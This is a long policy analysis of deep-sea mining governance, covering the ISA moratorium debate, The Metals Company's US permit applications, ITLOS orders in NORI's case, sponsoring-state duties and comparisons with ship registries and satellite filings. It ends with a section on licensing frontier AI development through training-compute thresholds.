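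The case for a pause is mainly that nobody knows enough about deep-sea life to set safe limits, while some of the damage from mining would be largely irreversible. Brazil told the Council in July that there was too little science to define some environmental thresholds. Vanuatu led informal talks on the difference between the "best available science" and "sufficient scientific evidence". The difference matters because a regulator can use the best available science about a species even if that is only a handful of samples. The Deep Sea Conservation Coalition adds that if the ISA cannot effectively regulate exploration, it is not ready to regulate mining.

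China argues that agreeing on the regulations is the most effective response to countries that try to mine outside the ISA. The ISA's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, told the Council that "the deep seabed needs rules now". The United States, which is not a member, also supports developing ISA rules, though it is considering applications under its own law. China's argument is limited because the regulations would not bind a country outside UNCLOS. They might still make the ISA route more attractive to companies, which would at least know what they had to pay and which standards they had to meet.

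Supporters of a finished code can also argue that contractors pay for much of the research that a pause is supposed to wait for. Contractors' falling spending suggests that they will do less of it if they see no prospect of mining. But the Commission's criticism of their studies weakens this argument, since more spending would not necessarily produce the answers regulators need. Governments could instead fund independent research, which would not depend on whether mining looked profitable.

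Brazil and the United Kingdom support a pause on mining but are still helping to write the code. Brazil wants more work on benefit-sharing, and the United Kingdom wants more on liability. The disagreement over a pause will be sharper if the regulations are ready before the science is, because governments would then have to decide whether complete rules are enough to begin mining.

For now, supporters of a pause have much of what they want without a formal moratorium, because the consensus rule lets any Council member among them delay the regulations. The two-year rule is the main weakness in their position. A resolution calling for a moratorium would probably not remove that weakness, because the rule is part of a treaty and a company could take the ISA to the Seabed Disputes Chamber if the Council refused to consider its application.

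## The Metals Company and United States licences outside the treaty

While the ISA's Council negotiates its mining regulations, The Metals Company has asked the United States, which is not a party to UNCLOS, for permission to mine. The Canadian firm owns two ISA contractors, NORI, which Nauru sponsors, and TOML, which Tonga sponsors. Grist's *The deep-sea mining industry got tired of waiting for international approval* reports that in March 2025 the ISA declined Nauru's request to set up a process for evaluating an application to mine. Days later The Metals Company announced that it would apply to the United States instead.

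More than 40 states, including the United Kingdom and China, criticized the plan. Leticia Carvalho, the ISA's Secretary-General, said that any unilateral action would violate international law. Gerard Barron, the company's chief executive, replied that "commercial industry is not welcome at the ISA".

### The American route

The company turned to the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 (DSHMRA). Congress passed the Act to govern American miners until an international regime was in place. UNCLOS created that regime, but the United States never joined, so the Act is still in force. NOAA, which also licenses satellite imaging, issues exploration licences and commercial recovery permits under the Act. No company has yet mined commercially under it.

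In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to speed up permits for deep-sea mining in and beyond American waters. Only US citizens and companies can get permission under DSHMRA, so the applicant is an American subsidiary, The Metals Company USA (TMC USA). It applied in April for a permit to mine about 25,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. In July 2025 it applied for two exploration licences there, and Perkins Coie's *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026) reports that NOAA opened those applications to public review on 23 December.

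On 21 January 2026, NOAA published a rule revising regulations from the 1980s, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). A company that already has enough exploration data can now apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. Some commenters argued that NOAA should have carried out an environmental review of the rule itself, but NOAA rejected this argument.

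TMC USA filed the first consolidated application the next day. It increased the area it wanted to mine to about 65,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Sri Lanka. Parts of this area overlap areas where NORI and TOML hold ISA exploration contracts.

The new procedure suits a company that has already explored under another regulator. In *NOAA Determines TMC USA’s Consolidated Deep-Seabed Mining Application is in Full Compliance* (2026), The Metals Company credits more than a decade of environmental studies and engineering by itself and its partners. NORI and TOML have held their ISA contracts for most of that time. The ISA gave them exclusive rights to explore so that they could prepare to mine under its rules, but the group can now use some of the results to avoid those rules.

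SeaX, American Metal Resources and American Deep Sea Minerals have since applied for exploration licences in the same zone, and Legal 500 cites reports that nine companies are in talks with the administration.

### Two applications at different stages

News reports often confuse TMC USA's exploration application for a tract called USA-B with its consolidated application, which covers a tract called USA-A. (It had also applied for a separate exploration licence for USA-A.)

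| | USA-B exploration application | Consolidated application |
|---|---|---|
| Area | About 122,000 square kilometres | About 65,000 square kilometres |
| What it would allow | Exploration | Exploration and commercial mining |
| Filed | July 2025 | 22 January 2026 |
| Status in early December 2026 | Certified in May | Fully compliant since April; no reported decision on certification |
| Steps left | Environmental impact statement, public comment, final decision | Certification, then the same steps |

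Certification means that NOAA has accepted that the application can go forward. NOAA must next draft an environmental impact statement and propose conditions for the licence. The headline of Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) is misleading, because NOAA had certified an application but had not issued any licence.

The consolidated application matters more because it could lead directly to mining. Marine Technology News' *NOAA Determines TMC USA’s Seabed Mining Application is in Substantial Compliance* (2026) covers a preliminary finding in March, and NOAA found the application fully compliant on 28 April. In May the company listed a draft impact statement, public comment and a final statement as later steps, and it expected the whole process to finish by the end of March 2027. In November it said it expected a decision, probably on certification,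 by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

On 30 September 2026 two conservation groups sued NOAA over its certification of an exploration application, presumably the one for USA-B. According to Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), the groups accuse NOAA of withholding material that DSHMRA requires it to make public, including studies of the likely effects and information on whether TMC USA qualifies for a licence.

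The groups' stated complaint is about procedure, not whether the United States may license mining in the Area, and the suit does not challenge the consolidated application. If they win, NOAA might only have to publish the documents and certify the application at issue again. But it would then have good reason to publish similar documents for the consolidated application, which would give opponents more information to use against it.

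The American licensing law, DSHMRA, lets anyone with a valid legal interest that mining may harm sue NOAA for failing to perform a required duty, or sue a permit holder for breaking the permit's conditions. The ISA gives outsiders no such right. The Seabed Disputes Chamber is open only to states, the ISA, contractors and a few related bodies, so an environmental group that could sue NOAA over a licence could not challenge an ISA contract there.

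Other cases concern the American continental shelf, where nobody disputes that the United States may license mining. Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Court rules against deep-sea mining lease near Mariana Islands* (2026) reports that a federal court found that plans to lease seabed near the Northern Mariana Islands violated the Endangered Species Act, two weeks after a similar ruling on American Samoa. The government held the American Samoa sale anyway, three days after that ruling. Truthout's *The Courts Could Sink Trump’s Deep-Sea Mining Plans* reports that environmental groups now want the court to void the sale. These rulings do not affect TMC USA's applications, but the government's response suggests that winning on procedure may not stop a determined government for long.

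### Can a state outside the treaty license mining in the Area?

The American argument starts from the rule that a treaty binds only the states that accept it. Before UNCLOS, the argument goes, any state could let its nationals mine the deep seabed, because mining was a freedom of the high seas, like fishing. On this view, other states could not take that freedom from the United States by agreeing to give it up among themselves. DSHMRA therefore claims authority over American citizens and disclaims sovereignty over the seabed or ownership of its minerals.

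Opponents reply that the main principles of Part XI, the part of UNCLOS that governs the Area, have become customary law and so bind non-parties. Article 137 prohibits any state or company from appropriating part of the Area, allows rights over its minerals only under the treaty's rules, and bars states from recognizing claims made any other way. In its July 2026 order in NORI's case, the Seabed Disputes Chamber held that the common heritage principle "determines the legal status of the Area and its resources". This helps the opponents, but the chamber was applying UNCLOS between a contractor and the ISA, and did not decide what binds the United States.

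Some good evidence supports the customary-law argument. The United States voted for the General Assembly's 1970 declaration on the common heritage of mankind, and the ISA now has more than 170 members. Perkins Coie notes that the United States, though not a party to UNCLOS, treats it as a statement of customary law.

On the usual view, a state is not bound by a customary rule if it objected consistently while the rule was forming. The United States passed DSHMRA before UNCLOS was finished, and since the 1980s it has accepted the treaty's rules on traditional uses of the sea while rejecting those on seabed mining. But its objection has not been entirely consistent. It signed but never ratified the 1994 Agreement, which revised the seabed rules largely to meet its concerns. Congress also intended DSHMRA to last only until an international regime existed.

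The opponents have a stronger case on the ban on appropriation than on the ISA's exclusive right to issue contracts. A general principle can become customary law through wide acceptance, but it is harder to see how a non-party could owe application fees to an organization it never joined, or be subject to its voting rules. The United States can therefore plausibly deny that its companies must apply to the ISA, but it is harder to defend giving one of them the minerals in a particular area, especially where the ISA has already granted exclusive rights. The comparison with fishing is weak here because nodules take millions of years to form, so a mined area has nothing left for anyone else.

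No court is likely to settle this soon, because the United States has not accepted the dispute procedures in UNCLOS. But even if the American argument is right, the duty of non-recognition could affect The Metals Company, because it still binds the states that joined UNCLOS. If TMC USA sent nodules to a refinery in Japan, which is a party to UNCLOS, Japan would have to decide whether treating the cargo as the company's property amounted to recognizing its claim. Legal 500 accordingly warns companies of risks under other countries' domestic laws as well as under American law.

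### The ISA's inquiry

The ISA has no contract with TMC USA and cannot fine it. It does have contracts with NORI and TOML, and is investigating whether they have helped TMC USA, their sister company, bypass the treaty. A&O Shearman attributes the inquiry largely to The Metals Company's move to the American system.

The Council ordered the inquiry on 21 July 2025. ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), the chamber's order in NORI's case, sets out what followed. The Council asked the Legal and Technical Commission to look for contractors that might be breaching their duty to respect the "multilateral legal framework", including through indirect actions. After all 21 contractors had denied any problem, the Commission picked out two for closer attention. On 16 March 2026 the Secretary-General sent NORI three questions from the Commission, with a deadline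 of 31 May:

- Had NORI done or planned anything, directly or indirectly, that might contribute to the appropriation of the Area or its resources outside UNCLOS?
- Had it done or planned anything inconsistent with its exclusive rights in its contract area?
- Did any of this include sharing data from its exploration work with anyone outside the contract?

TOML received the same questions, as ITLOS records in the order in its case.

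An exclusive contract normally gives a company a reason to protect its area from rivals, so the ISA can rely on the company to complain if someone else enters it. NORI has little reason to complain about TMC USA because they have the same parent company. If their areas overlap and NORI does not object, the ISA loses support it would usually have from a contractor.

Data sharing may be the easiest to investigate, because it leaves records. Sharing unpublished data on where the richest nodules lie would be a stronger basis for a complaint than sharing public environmental data, which anyone, including a sister company, can use in an application to NOAA. Investing News Network reports that in April 2026 the company submitted ten years of biological and chemical sample data to DeepData, the ISA's open-access database.

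NORI did not answer the questions. On 21 April it asked what procedure the Commission was following and what the legal basis for the questions was. The Commission's chair replied that the Commission was not in session and that she could not take a position on her own. NORI declared a dispute on 18 May and filed its case on 5 June, as did TOML. The ISA later moved the deadline to 5 July and offered talks, which the companies declined.

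### The orders of 18 July 2026

These were the first disputes about the Area to come before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, which until then had only given its 2011 advisory opinion. NORI and TOML asked for provisional measures, which are temporary orders to protect a party's rights until the final judgment. The chamber held joint hearings on 2 and 3 July and issued its orders on 18 July.

The ISA argued that the chamber had no jurisdiction because UNCLOS bars it from reviewing the ISA's discretionary powers, including the power to question contractors. The judges agreed that they could not review how the ISA used its discretion. But they held that whether the ISA followed due process was a separate matter, since it has no discretion to ignore its own procedural rules. In March, the Council had told the Commission to ensure due process "at every stage" of the inquiry.

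NORI then had to show that the right it claimed was plausible, and that it might suffer irreparable harm before the final judgment. The ISA did not deny that NORI had a right to due process, but argued that the case was premature because the ISA had only asked for information and had made no findings. It also argued that any loss would be financial, so money could repair it.

The chamber disagreed, reasoning that compensation may not make up for a company's lost chance to respond before officials decide. The judges found the ISA's promises to respect due process too general, and the ISA had not answered NORI's request for clarification.

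| What NORI asked for | What the chamber ordered |
|---|---|
| Suspend the inquiry and take no further steps in it | No suspension; the ISA must follow its legal framework, including due process |
| Publish or rely on no findings from the inquiry | No such ban; the ISA must explain the procedure and the questions so that NORI can answer meaningfully |
| Keep the inquiry from harming NORI's application to extend its contract | The ISA must follow due process in the extension procedure too |
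| Stop the ISA from aggravating the dispute | Both sides must cooperate and avoid aggravating it |

The chamber used its power to order measures different from those NORI had requested, without formally rejecting its request for a suspension. The three measures summarised in ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026) allow the inquiry to continue. NORI also has to engage "in a constructive manner" with the ISA, so it cannot keep asking for clarification indefinitely. Each side had to report on its compliance by 31 August and pay its own costs.

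The Metals Company presented the orders as a victory. Its statement *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026) reports that TOML won the same protections as NORI, and quotes Barron as saying the chamber has "unanimously confirmed" the companies' legal rights. That is partly fair, because the ISA had asked the judges to reject every request. But the statement does not mention that NORI asked for a suspension and did not get one. The chamber found NORI's right plausible, but left open whether the ISA had violated it and whether the chamber would have jurisdiction over the full case.

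The judges also noted that a contractor gets no independent title to the resources of the Area, and may do only what UNCLOS, the ISA's rules and its contract allow. The ISA could rely on this later. NORI would struggle to argue that its ISA contract gave it rights it could pass on to TMC USA, though it could still argue that TMC USA's applications are not NORI's own conduct.

### The extension of NORI's contract

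NORI's 15-year contract was due to expire on 22 July 2026, and NORI had applied in January for a five-year extension. On 29 June the president of the chamber hearing NORI's lawsuit told both sides to do nothing that might undermine a future order. In response, the ISA advised the Commission to stop considering the extension, although NORI wanted the review to continue. The Commission resumed the review in early July, after NORI made clear that it did not want the contract to lapse.

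The ISA promised the chamber that it would keep the extension entirely separate from the inquiry. On 20 July, two days after the orders, the Council approved the Commission's recommendation to extend the contract for five years, according to PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026). (Nauru has renamed itself Naoero.)

The extension does not clear NORI, because the ISA had promised not to use the inquiry against it. This meant, oddly, that the Council granted five more years without first finding out whether NORI had used its exploration work to help a competitor to the ISA, even though an extension depends partly on the contractor's good faith. A short extension until the inquiry finished might have been better, if the ISA's rules allowed it.

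The ISA also had a practical reason to keep the contract, because it can question NORI, demand its records and threaten it with penalties only while NORI is a contractor. If the contract had expired, TMC USA could have continued with its American application, and the ISA would have had less leverage over the group. Greenpeace nevertheless wants the ISA to take "unified action" against companies and countries that try to mine on their own, according to blue News.

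### What Nauru and Tonga have to do

Nauru sponsors NORI and Tonga sponsors TOML, but neither state sponsors TMC USA. They have no authority over an American company that applies to an American agency, so neither is in breach merely because TMC USA has applied to NOAA.

Nauru and Tonga do have authority over what their own contractors contribute. To show due diligence, Nauru should at least get NORI's answers to the Commission's three questions and check them against the company's records. If NORI has given TMC USA confidential exploration data, Nauru should find out whether the contract allowed this and stop any further transfers that the contract does not allow. Tonga should do the same with TOML, whose contract is due to expire on 11 January 2027.

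It is less clear whether a sponsor must also treat the companies as one group. The clause the Council relied on covers a contractor's employees, subcontractors, agents and anyone else working for it under the contract. TMC USA is pursuing its own application, so it does not obviously fit any of these descriptions. But if separate incorporation were always enough to avoid the clause, any contractor could explore under the ISA's protection and then mine through a sister company in a non-party state. The best compromise is probably for the sponsor to disregard the sister company's own acts but closely examine everything the contractor does to help it.

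So far Nauru has focused on defending NORI. It told the chamber that the case was about whether the inquiry was fair, not whether NORI had complied. The ISA tried to postpone Nauru's participation, but the chamber held that a sponsor has a right to take part even at this early stage. Nauru was entitled to insist on a fair procedure, and it can do so while also investigating NORI. Under the July order, sponsors are expected to cooperate with the ISA, and leaving the ISA's questions unanswered once it has explained them would be hard to reconcile with that.

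Nauru's agreement with NORI makes this harder, because it entitles Nauru to large payments if a sister company mines under an American permit. Nauru therefore stands to profit from conduct it is supposed to help the ISA investigate. As a party to UNCLOS, Nauru also has a duty not to recognize rights to minerals taken outside the treaty. Taking the money would not necessarily amount to recognition, but other states could reasonably ask Nauru to explain why it doesn't.

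Neither state has to withdraw its sponsorship now, because the ISA has not found a breach. If it finds one, due diligence would require a response that fits what the contractor did, such as an order to stop sharing data, a penalty, or termination for a serious and continuing breach. Withdrawal would not stop TMC USA, which does not need a sponsor.

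## Companies that choose a lenient state

Swarm launched its satellites from India after the American regulator turned it down, and The Metals Company applied to the United States when the ISA was not ready to let it mine. In a common area, a company that dislikes one regulator's answer can often ask another. If permission from any state is enough to operate there, a strict state's rules bind only the companies that choose to remain under them.

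A company mining on land has to accept the terms of the country that has the ore. On the deep seabed, several governments could sponsor a company to work the same deposit. Suppose a strict government's conditions would cost the company $20 million a year and a lenient government's only $5 million. The company could pay the lenient government a $5 million annual fee and still save $10 million a year. That government keeps the whole fee, while most of any environmental damage falls on an area that belongs to no state. The strict government loses the income and its control over the company, which gives it a reason to relax its own rules.

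### Equal duties for rich and poor sponsors

The Seabed Disputes Chamber of ITLOS had to address this problem in its 2011 opinion because Nauru feared liabilities it could not pay. According to the opinion, Nauru argued that such risks might keep developing states out of seabed mining, although UNCLOS is supposed to promote their participation.

The judges replied that UNCLOS promotes that participation only "as specifically provided for" in Part XI. Part XI gives developing states specific advantages, including access to reserved areas, training and help in obtaining technology. But its general rules on sponsors' responsibility and liability contain no concession for poorer states, so the judges held that these rules apply equally to all sponsors.

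The judges also gave a policy reason: if poor sponsoring states owed less, companies in rich countries could set up subsidiaries in poor ones to get lighter regulation. They warned that if such sponsors "of convenience" multiplied, the strictest environmental standards would no longer apply everywhere. Some rules, such as the one on precaution, do allow for a state's capabilities. For these, the judges looked to the state's scientific and technical capability in the relevant field. They added that developing states should receive help.

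Under the ruling, choosing a poor state as its sponsor no longer gives a company a legal advantage, but it still gives a practical one. A government with three inspectors owes the same diligence as one with 300, but a company can expect fewer inspections from it. If those inspections prove inadequate, the government has breached its duty of diligence, not the company. The company therefore has little to lose by choosing a weak sponsor, unless another rule brings in a stronger one.

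### Two readings of "effective control"

Under UNCLOS, if another member state or its nationals effectively control a company, that state must sponsor it too. This rule could stop a parent company from using a foreign subsidiary to escape its home government, but only if ownership counts as control.

*Briefing paper on Effective Control* (2024), a document on the ISA's website, notes that none of the ISA's rules clearly defines "effective control". Under the regulatory reading it describes, effective control lies with the state that has legal power to regulate the company, which is determined mainly by where the company is registered. ISA's *Effective Control Discussion Paper* (2023) associates the alternative, an economic reading, with the state of the ultimate economic controller.

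The regulatory reading is simple to use, but it means the rule on a second sponsor would almost never apply, because a company's state of registration is normally also its state of nationality. The Deep Sea Conservation Coalition (DSCC, 2023) finds further evidence against this reading in the rule on reserved areas. A company that applies for a reserved area must be sponsored by a developing state and be under the effective control of that state or another developing state. The second condition would add nothing if registration were enough to establish effective control.

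*Effective control and state sponsorship in deep seabed mining* reports that the ISA has nevertheless accepted registration in the sponsoring state as sufficient in practice. The article recommends a definition that combines regulatory and economic control. Ownership alone would be a difficult test, because a listed company can have thousands of shareholders in dozens of countries, none of whom directs it.

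### Who controls NORI and TOML

When NORI and TOML applied for reserved areas in 2008, both were subsidiaries of Nautilus Minerals. Poisel reports that the mining companies Teck Cominco and Anglo American were among Nautilus's largest shareholders. According to a 2011 ISA document, Nautilus had since sold its entire interest in NORI to two Nauruan foundations with equal shares, and NORI was under Nauru's effective control. Scoop's *Deep Seabed Minerals Licence For Nauru* (2012) names the foundations as the Nauru Health and Environment Foundation and the Nauru Education and Training Foundation. TOML still belonged to Nautilus in July 2011, when the Council approved both applications.

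Both companies later came under DeepGreen, a private company from British Columbia. Greenpeace's *Claiming the Commons* (2026) reports that DeepGreen's founder, David Heydon, had been chief executive of Nautilus until 2008, and that Gerard Barron, who now runs The Metals Company, was an early investor in Nautilus. In 2021 DeepGreen merged with a listed shell company to form The Metals Company, which has its headquarters in Vancouver. Even Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *TMC, NORI and TOML Challenge the ISA*, an article sympathetic to the company, calls NORI and TOML controlled subsidiaries of The Metals Company.

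| Company and date | Owner | Sponsors needed if registration decides | Sponsors needed if ownership decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORI, 2008 | Nautilus | Nauru | Nauru and Nautilus's home state, presumably Canada |
| NORI, 2011 | Two Nauruan foundations | Nauru | Nauru, unless Nautilus kept control in some other way |
| TOML, 2008 and 2011 | Nautilus | Tonga | Tonga and Nautilus's home state |
| NORI, 2026 | The Metals Company | Nauru | Nauru and Canada |
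| TOML, 2026 | The Metals Company | Tonga | Tonga and Canada |

Under an economic test, such a subsidiary would need certificates from both the developing state and the developed one before it could get a contract, as a study by the ISA and Commonwealth Secretariat confirms. Canada supports a moratorium on seabed mining, so it might well refuse to issue one. NORI and TOML could then lose their contracts, because a contractor must keep every sponsorship it needs. Their reserved areas would also be in doubt, since Canada is not a developing state.

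The transfer to the foundations may have put NORI under Nauruan control on either reading, although a former Nautilus chief executive sat on its board. But NORI's later return to foreign ownership shows why a single check at the application stage is not enough, because a company could pass an ownership test with local shareholders, win its contract, and then be sold to a foreign parent.

In a briefing to the ISA, Greenpeace (2026) argues that NORI, TOML and TMC USA are legally separate but follow one strategy under their parent's direct control. If so, Nauru and Tonga supervise companies whose parent makes their main decisions in Vancouver.

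### The draft control test of 2026

Governments have begun looking for a test between registration and ownership. *Effective Control* (2025), a handout from the July 2025 session, proposed a definition built around a "Controlling State" other than the state of nationality. The Netherlands and Canada's *Standard on Effective Control of an applicant or Contractor* (2026) based the test on whose instructions the company actually has to follow in its seabed operations. The controller could be the company's state of nationality, another member state, or that other state's nationals, but only one of them at a time.

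The company would have to disclose its shareholders, the chain of ownership above it, voting rights, and any debt that can turn into voting shares. The ISA's Legal and Technical Commission would then look for powers such as the right to appoint most of the directors. A small shareholder could count as having control if its shares carried extra votes. An ordinary bank loan would rarely count as control, and economic dependence would count only if it came with specific rights to direct the work.

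The state of nationality could show that it controls the company by pointing to a contract or national laws that put its instructions above the parent company's. Laws that only make the company comply with its ISA contract would not be enough, because every sponsor already needs those. The state would also need working agencies that could give such instructions. The Netherlands and Canada say in their *Introductory Note to Standard on Effective Control of an applicant or Contractor* (2026) that examining the state of nationality's powers first does not create a presumption in its favour.

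Nauru would find it hard to pass this test for NORI. Its sponsorship agreement limits when it can suspend work and lets NORI seek compensation for new laws, so NORI's parent company seems to have more say over daily operations. Nauru could negotiate stronger powers over NORI, which would be a useful effect of the test. Otherwise, the parent's home state would have to share the job of sponsoring the company.

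The draft has two weaknesses. It doesn't specify how far the Commission should look beyond a company's immediate owner to the parent companies and individuals above it. A parent could exploit this by owning the contractor through a holding company in a convenient country. Like UNCLOS, the draft also counts only control by member states and their nationals. If the controlling parent were American, there would be no second member state to bring in, because the United States is not a party to UNCLOS.

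The test would apply to mining contracts, not to the exploration contracts that NORI and TOML hold now. Delegates supported the factual approach in a preliminary discussion, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 17 July 2026* (2026). Some asked what would happen if there were two potential controllers, according to the Bulletin's report on the whole session. The Netherlands wants the standard in place before the ISA considers any application to mine.

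### Flags of convenience

The chamber took its phrase "of convenience" from shipping, where companies have chosen lenient states for about a century. A ship on the high seas is mainly under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies. Many states register only ships with local owners or crews, but an open registry accepts foreign owners for a fee. The open registries of Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands hold roughly 45% of the world fleet by carrying capacity. Greek, Chinese and Japanese owners, however, control much of the world's shipping. Private firms in the US state of Virginia run the Liberian and Marshallese registries.

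Article 91 of UNCLOS lets each state set its own conditions for registering ships but requires a "genuine link" between the ship and the state, which it does not define. A 1986 United Nations convention was meant to define the link through requirements on ownership, crewing and management, but too few states joined for it to enter into force.

ITLOS considered the genuine link requirement in the *M/V Saiga (No. 2)* case of 1999. Guinea had arrested a tanker that was selling fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. The ship flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, but had a Cypriot owner, a Scottish manager, a Swiss charterer and a Ukrainian crew. Guinea argued that it did not have to recognize the flag state's claims because the ship had no genuine link to that state. The tribunal rejected this argument, holding that the requirement exists to make flag states carry out their duties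 more effectively and does not give other states grounds to challenge a registration.

In the *M/V Virginia G* case of 2014, about a Panamanian tanker that Guinea-Bissau had arrested, the tribunal went further. It held that the genuine link requirement means the flag state must exercise effective jurisdiction and control over a ship once it is registered, and is not a condition for registration. A state can therefore sell registration to a foreign owner as long as it then supervises the ship.

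These rulings make open registries themselves hard to challenge, so other states have focused on the ships. A merchant ship eventually has to enter a port, where the local government has jurisdiction and can inspect it. In 1982, four years after the Liberian-flagged tanker *Amoco Cadiz* spilled its cargo off Brittany, a group of European governments signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding to coordinate their inspections. Other regions have since made similar agreements. Inspectors can detain a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it, even if its flag state has not joined the safety treaty they are applying.

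In the Paris region, about 4% of inspections in recent years have ended with the ship being detained. The participating governments place each flag on a white, grey or black list based on its record over three years, and they inspect ships from poorly performing flags more often. They can also ban a ship after repeated detentions. An owner who chooses a careless registry may therefore lose more in delays than it saves in fees, and registries have a commercial reason to turn away bad ships.

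The results of open and traditional registries overlap. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have long been on the white list, but Panama dropped to the grey list in 2023, and the black list has included Cameroon, Togo and the Comoros. Port inspectors can detect worn equipment more easily than what a crew did at sea, and they cannot check ships that avoid strict ports. Some tankers that carry sanctioned oil have moved to little-known registries or flown the flags of states that never registered them.

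### Orbital positions and frequencies

Satellite operators need radio frequencies they can use without interfering with other satellites. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates the use of these frequencies, accepts filings from governments, not companies. Satellites covered by an earlier filing generally have priority over those covered by a later one. The ITU's rules do not require a company to be based in the state that files for it, or to have any other substantial connection with that state.

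Tonga had no satellites, but over two years starting in 1988 it filed for 16 positions in geostationary orbit above the Pacific. It planned to lease them to foreign operators through a company called Tongasat. Intelsat, then an intergovernmental satellite organization, objected that Tonga was claiming the positions to make money and did not need them for its own communications. Tonga eventually kept six.

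Tonga filed for satellites that might never exist, and so did larger states. In 1997 ITU members agreed to require evidence that a project was real, including the names of the satellite's manufacturer and launch company. The ITU later began charging for filings to recover its costs. A state now has seven years to bring its frequencies into use, or it loses its priority.

One satellite can hold a geostationary position, but a constellation in low orbit may need thousands. Under the seven-year rule, an operator could have secured rights to a whole constellation by launching a single satellite. In 2019 ITU members therefore added milestones for constellations in the main commercial frequency bands. An operator must deploy 10% of its satellites within two years after the seven-year deadline, half within five years and all within seven.

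In 2021, after the ITU had adopted the milestones, Rwanda filed for 327,320 satellites for a project linked to E-Space, a company founded by the American entrepreneur Greg Wyler. To meet the first milestone, the project would need about 32,700 satellites in orbit by 2030, more than all operators have ever launched. If it falls short, the ITU will cut its rights to ten times the number it has deployed.

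All these changes address speculative claims rather than lenient supervision. If E-Space launched every satellite on time, the ITU would have no objection to its choice of Rwanda. The countries where an operator wants to sell its services have stronger control, because a state that files for a constellation, such as Tonga or Rwanda, cannot give it access to American or European customers. The United States, for example, applies a five-year disposal rule to foreign satellites that serve its market.

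### Which remedies work

| Remedy | What it changes | How a company can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal duties for all sponsors | A poor state no longer owes less | Choose a state that cannot enforce its rules |
| Control test | The parent's home state may also have to sponsor | Rearrange ownership, or put the parent outside UNCLOS |
| Inspection in port | A second government checks the ship | Use ports with weak inspections |
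| Market access conditions | Customers' governments set rules for foreign operators | Serve other markets |

Unlike the other two remedies, port inspection and market access do not depend on the lenient state's cooperation. The government that imposes the condition can enforce it by holding the ship or refusing the licence, and it often has a reason to do so because it has its own coast or satellites to protect. These controls work better when governments share their results, as in shipping, where a ship then cannot escape a bad record by sailing to the next port.

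States could enforce seabed mining rules at the ports and refineries that receive the minerals. A port inspector could check a mining ship's equipment and records, but not the condition of the seabed thousands of kilometres away. A refining country could demand independent monitoring data before it let the nodules in. This would work only if the main refining countries agreed to do the same, because otherwise the miner could choose a lenient buyer just as it had chosen a lenient sponsor. Satellites don't return to port for inspection, so market access matters more in space.

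### The case for small sponsors

Small states object to the assumption that a foreign partner makes them sponsors of convenience. UNCLOS reserves areas for developing countries, many of which cannot afford to explore them alone. If foreign capital disqualified their companies, the reserved areas would go mainly to the few developing states rich enough to do without it. Nauru (2024) told the ISA's Council that small island sponsors had built their laws around due diligence, including effective regulatory control over the companies they sponsor.

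Nauru's 2025 regulations provide some support for this. They allow for observers, real-time monitoring, emergency directions and whistle-blowing, and require a sponsored company to report changes in its ownership or control. ISA delegates were still arguing about real-time data a year later. Liberia's record in Paris inspections likewise suggests that a state with mostly foreign customers can keep reasonable standards, at least when other governments check the results.

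A small regulator with good rules may still be unable to enforce them against a company that pays for its own supervision. At the July 2026 session, the Maui Nui Makai Network, an observer group, warned that contractors could take advantage of Pacific states that lack the practical means to control them. The risk comes from a sponsor's weak bargaining position as well as its size, so a larger state that badly wanted the revenue could face it too.

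A second sponsor could help with this. Canada could supply inspectors and expertise that Nauru cannot afford, and if both governments failed in their duties, Nauru would not be the only one liable. But Canada could also end the project by refusing to sponsor it, which would leave Nauru without the income and role in seabed mining that UNCLOS was meant to offer it.

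## Which AI activities and which state the model would cover

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Like satellite operators and seabed miners, these companies are few in number, they need large facilities, and their mistakes can harm people in other countries. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the cost of their systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and their number in the United States at five to ten. A government could license that many companies individually.

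To extend the space or seabed arrangement to frontier AI developers, governments would have to decide which event needs permission and which state must give it. The event is easier to identify in space and seabed law, because a launch or a mining contract has a clear date and place. Both bodies of law also deal with areas that belong to no state, whereas an AI developer works in data centres on some state's territory.

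### The event that needs permission

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides development into assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it, and argues that governments could require a licence at any of these stages.

A large training run is the AI activity most like a space launch. The developer uses thousands of specialized chips to adjust a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. A training licence would let a regulator require good security before there is a model to steal. Smith warns that licensing only deployment would miss the risk of theft, because a rival country could take a model from an insecure data centre before its release.

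The regulator would have to decide which training runs are large enough to license. The usual proposal is a compute threshold, a number of training calculations above which a developer needs a license. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in September 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and an amendment added a minimum cost of $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research had shown that models above this line were especially dangerous. The figure was a rough proxy for the next generation of models.

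Regulators often use proxies. Canada's 10-centimetre minimum for satellites is a proxy for whether radar can track them. Training compute is a less stable proxy for an AI model's capability, because the relationship between the two has been changing. In September 2024 the American company OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before it answers and performs better when given more time to compute. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding, although it would almost certainly have fallen below the California threshold. A compute threshold could also miss a large group of small models working together.

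Compute is also hard to count. Training runs fail and restart from a saved point, and developers use one model to generate training data for another. A regulator has to decide whether to count the repeated work and the compute used to generate the data. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to exploit this uncertainty to stay just under the threshold. Launch regulators have an easier job because it is clear when a rocket has launched.

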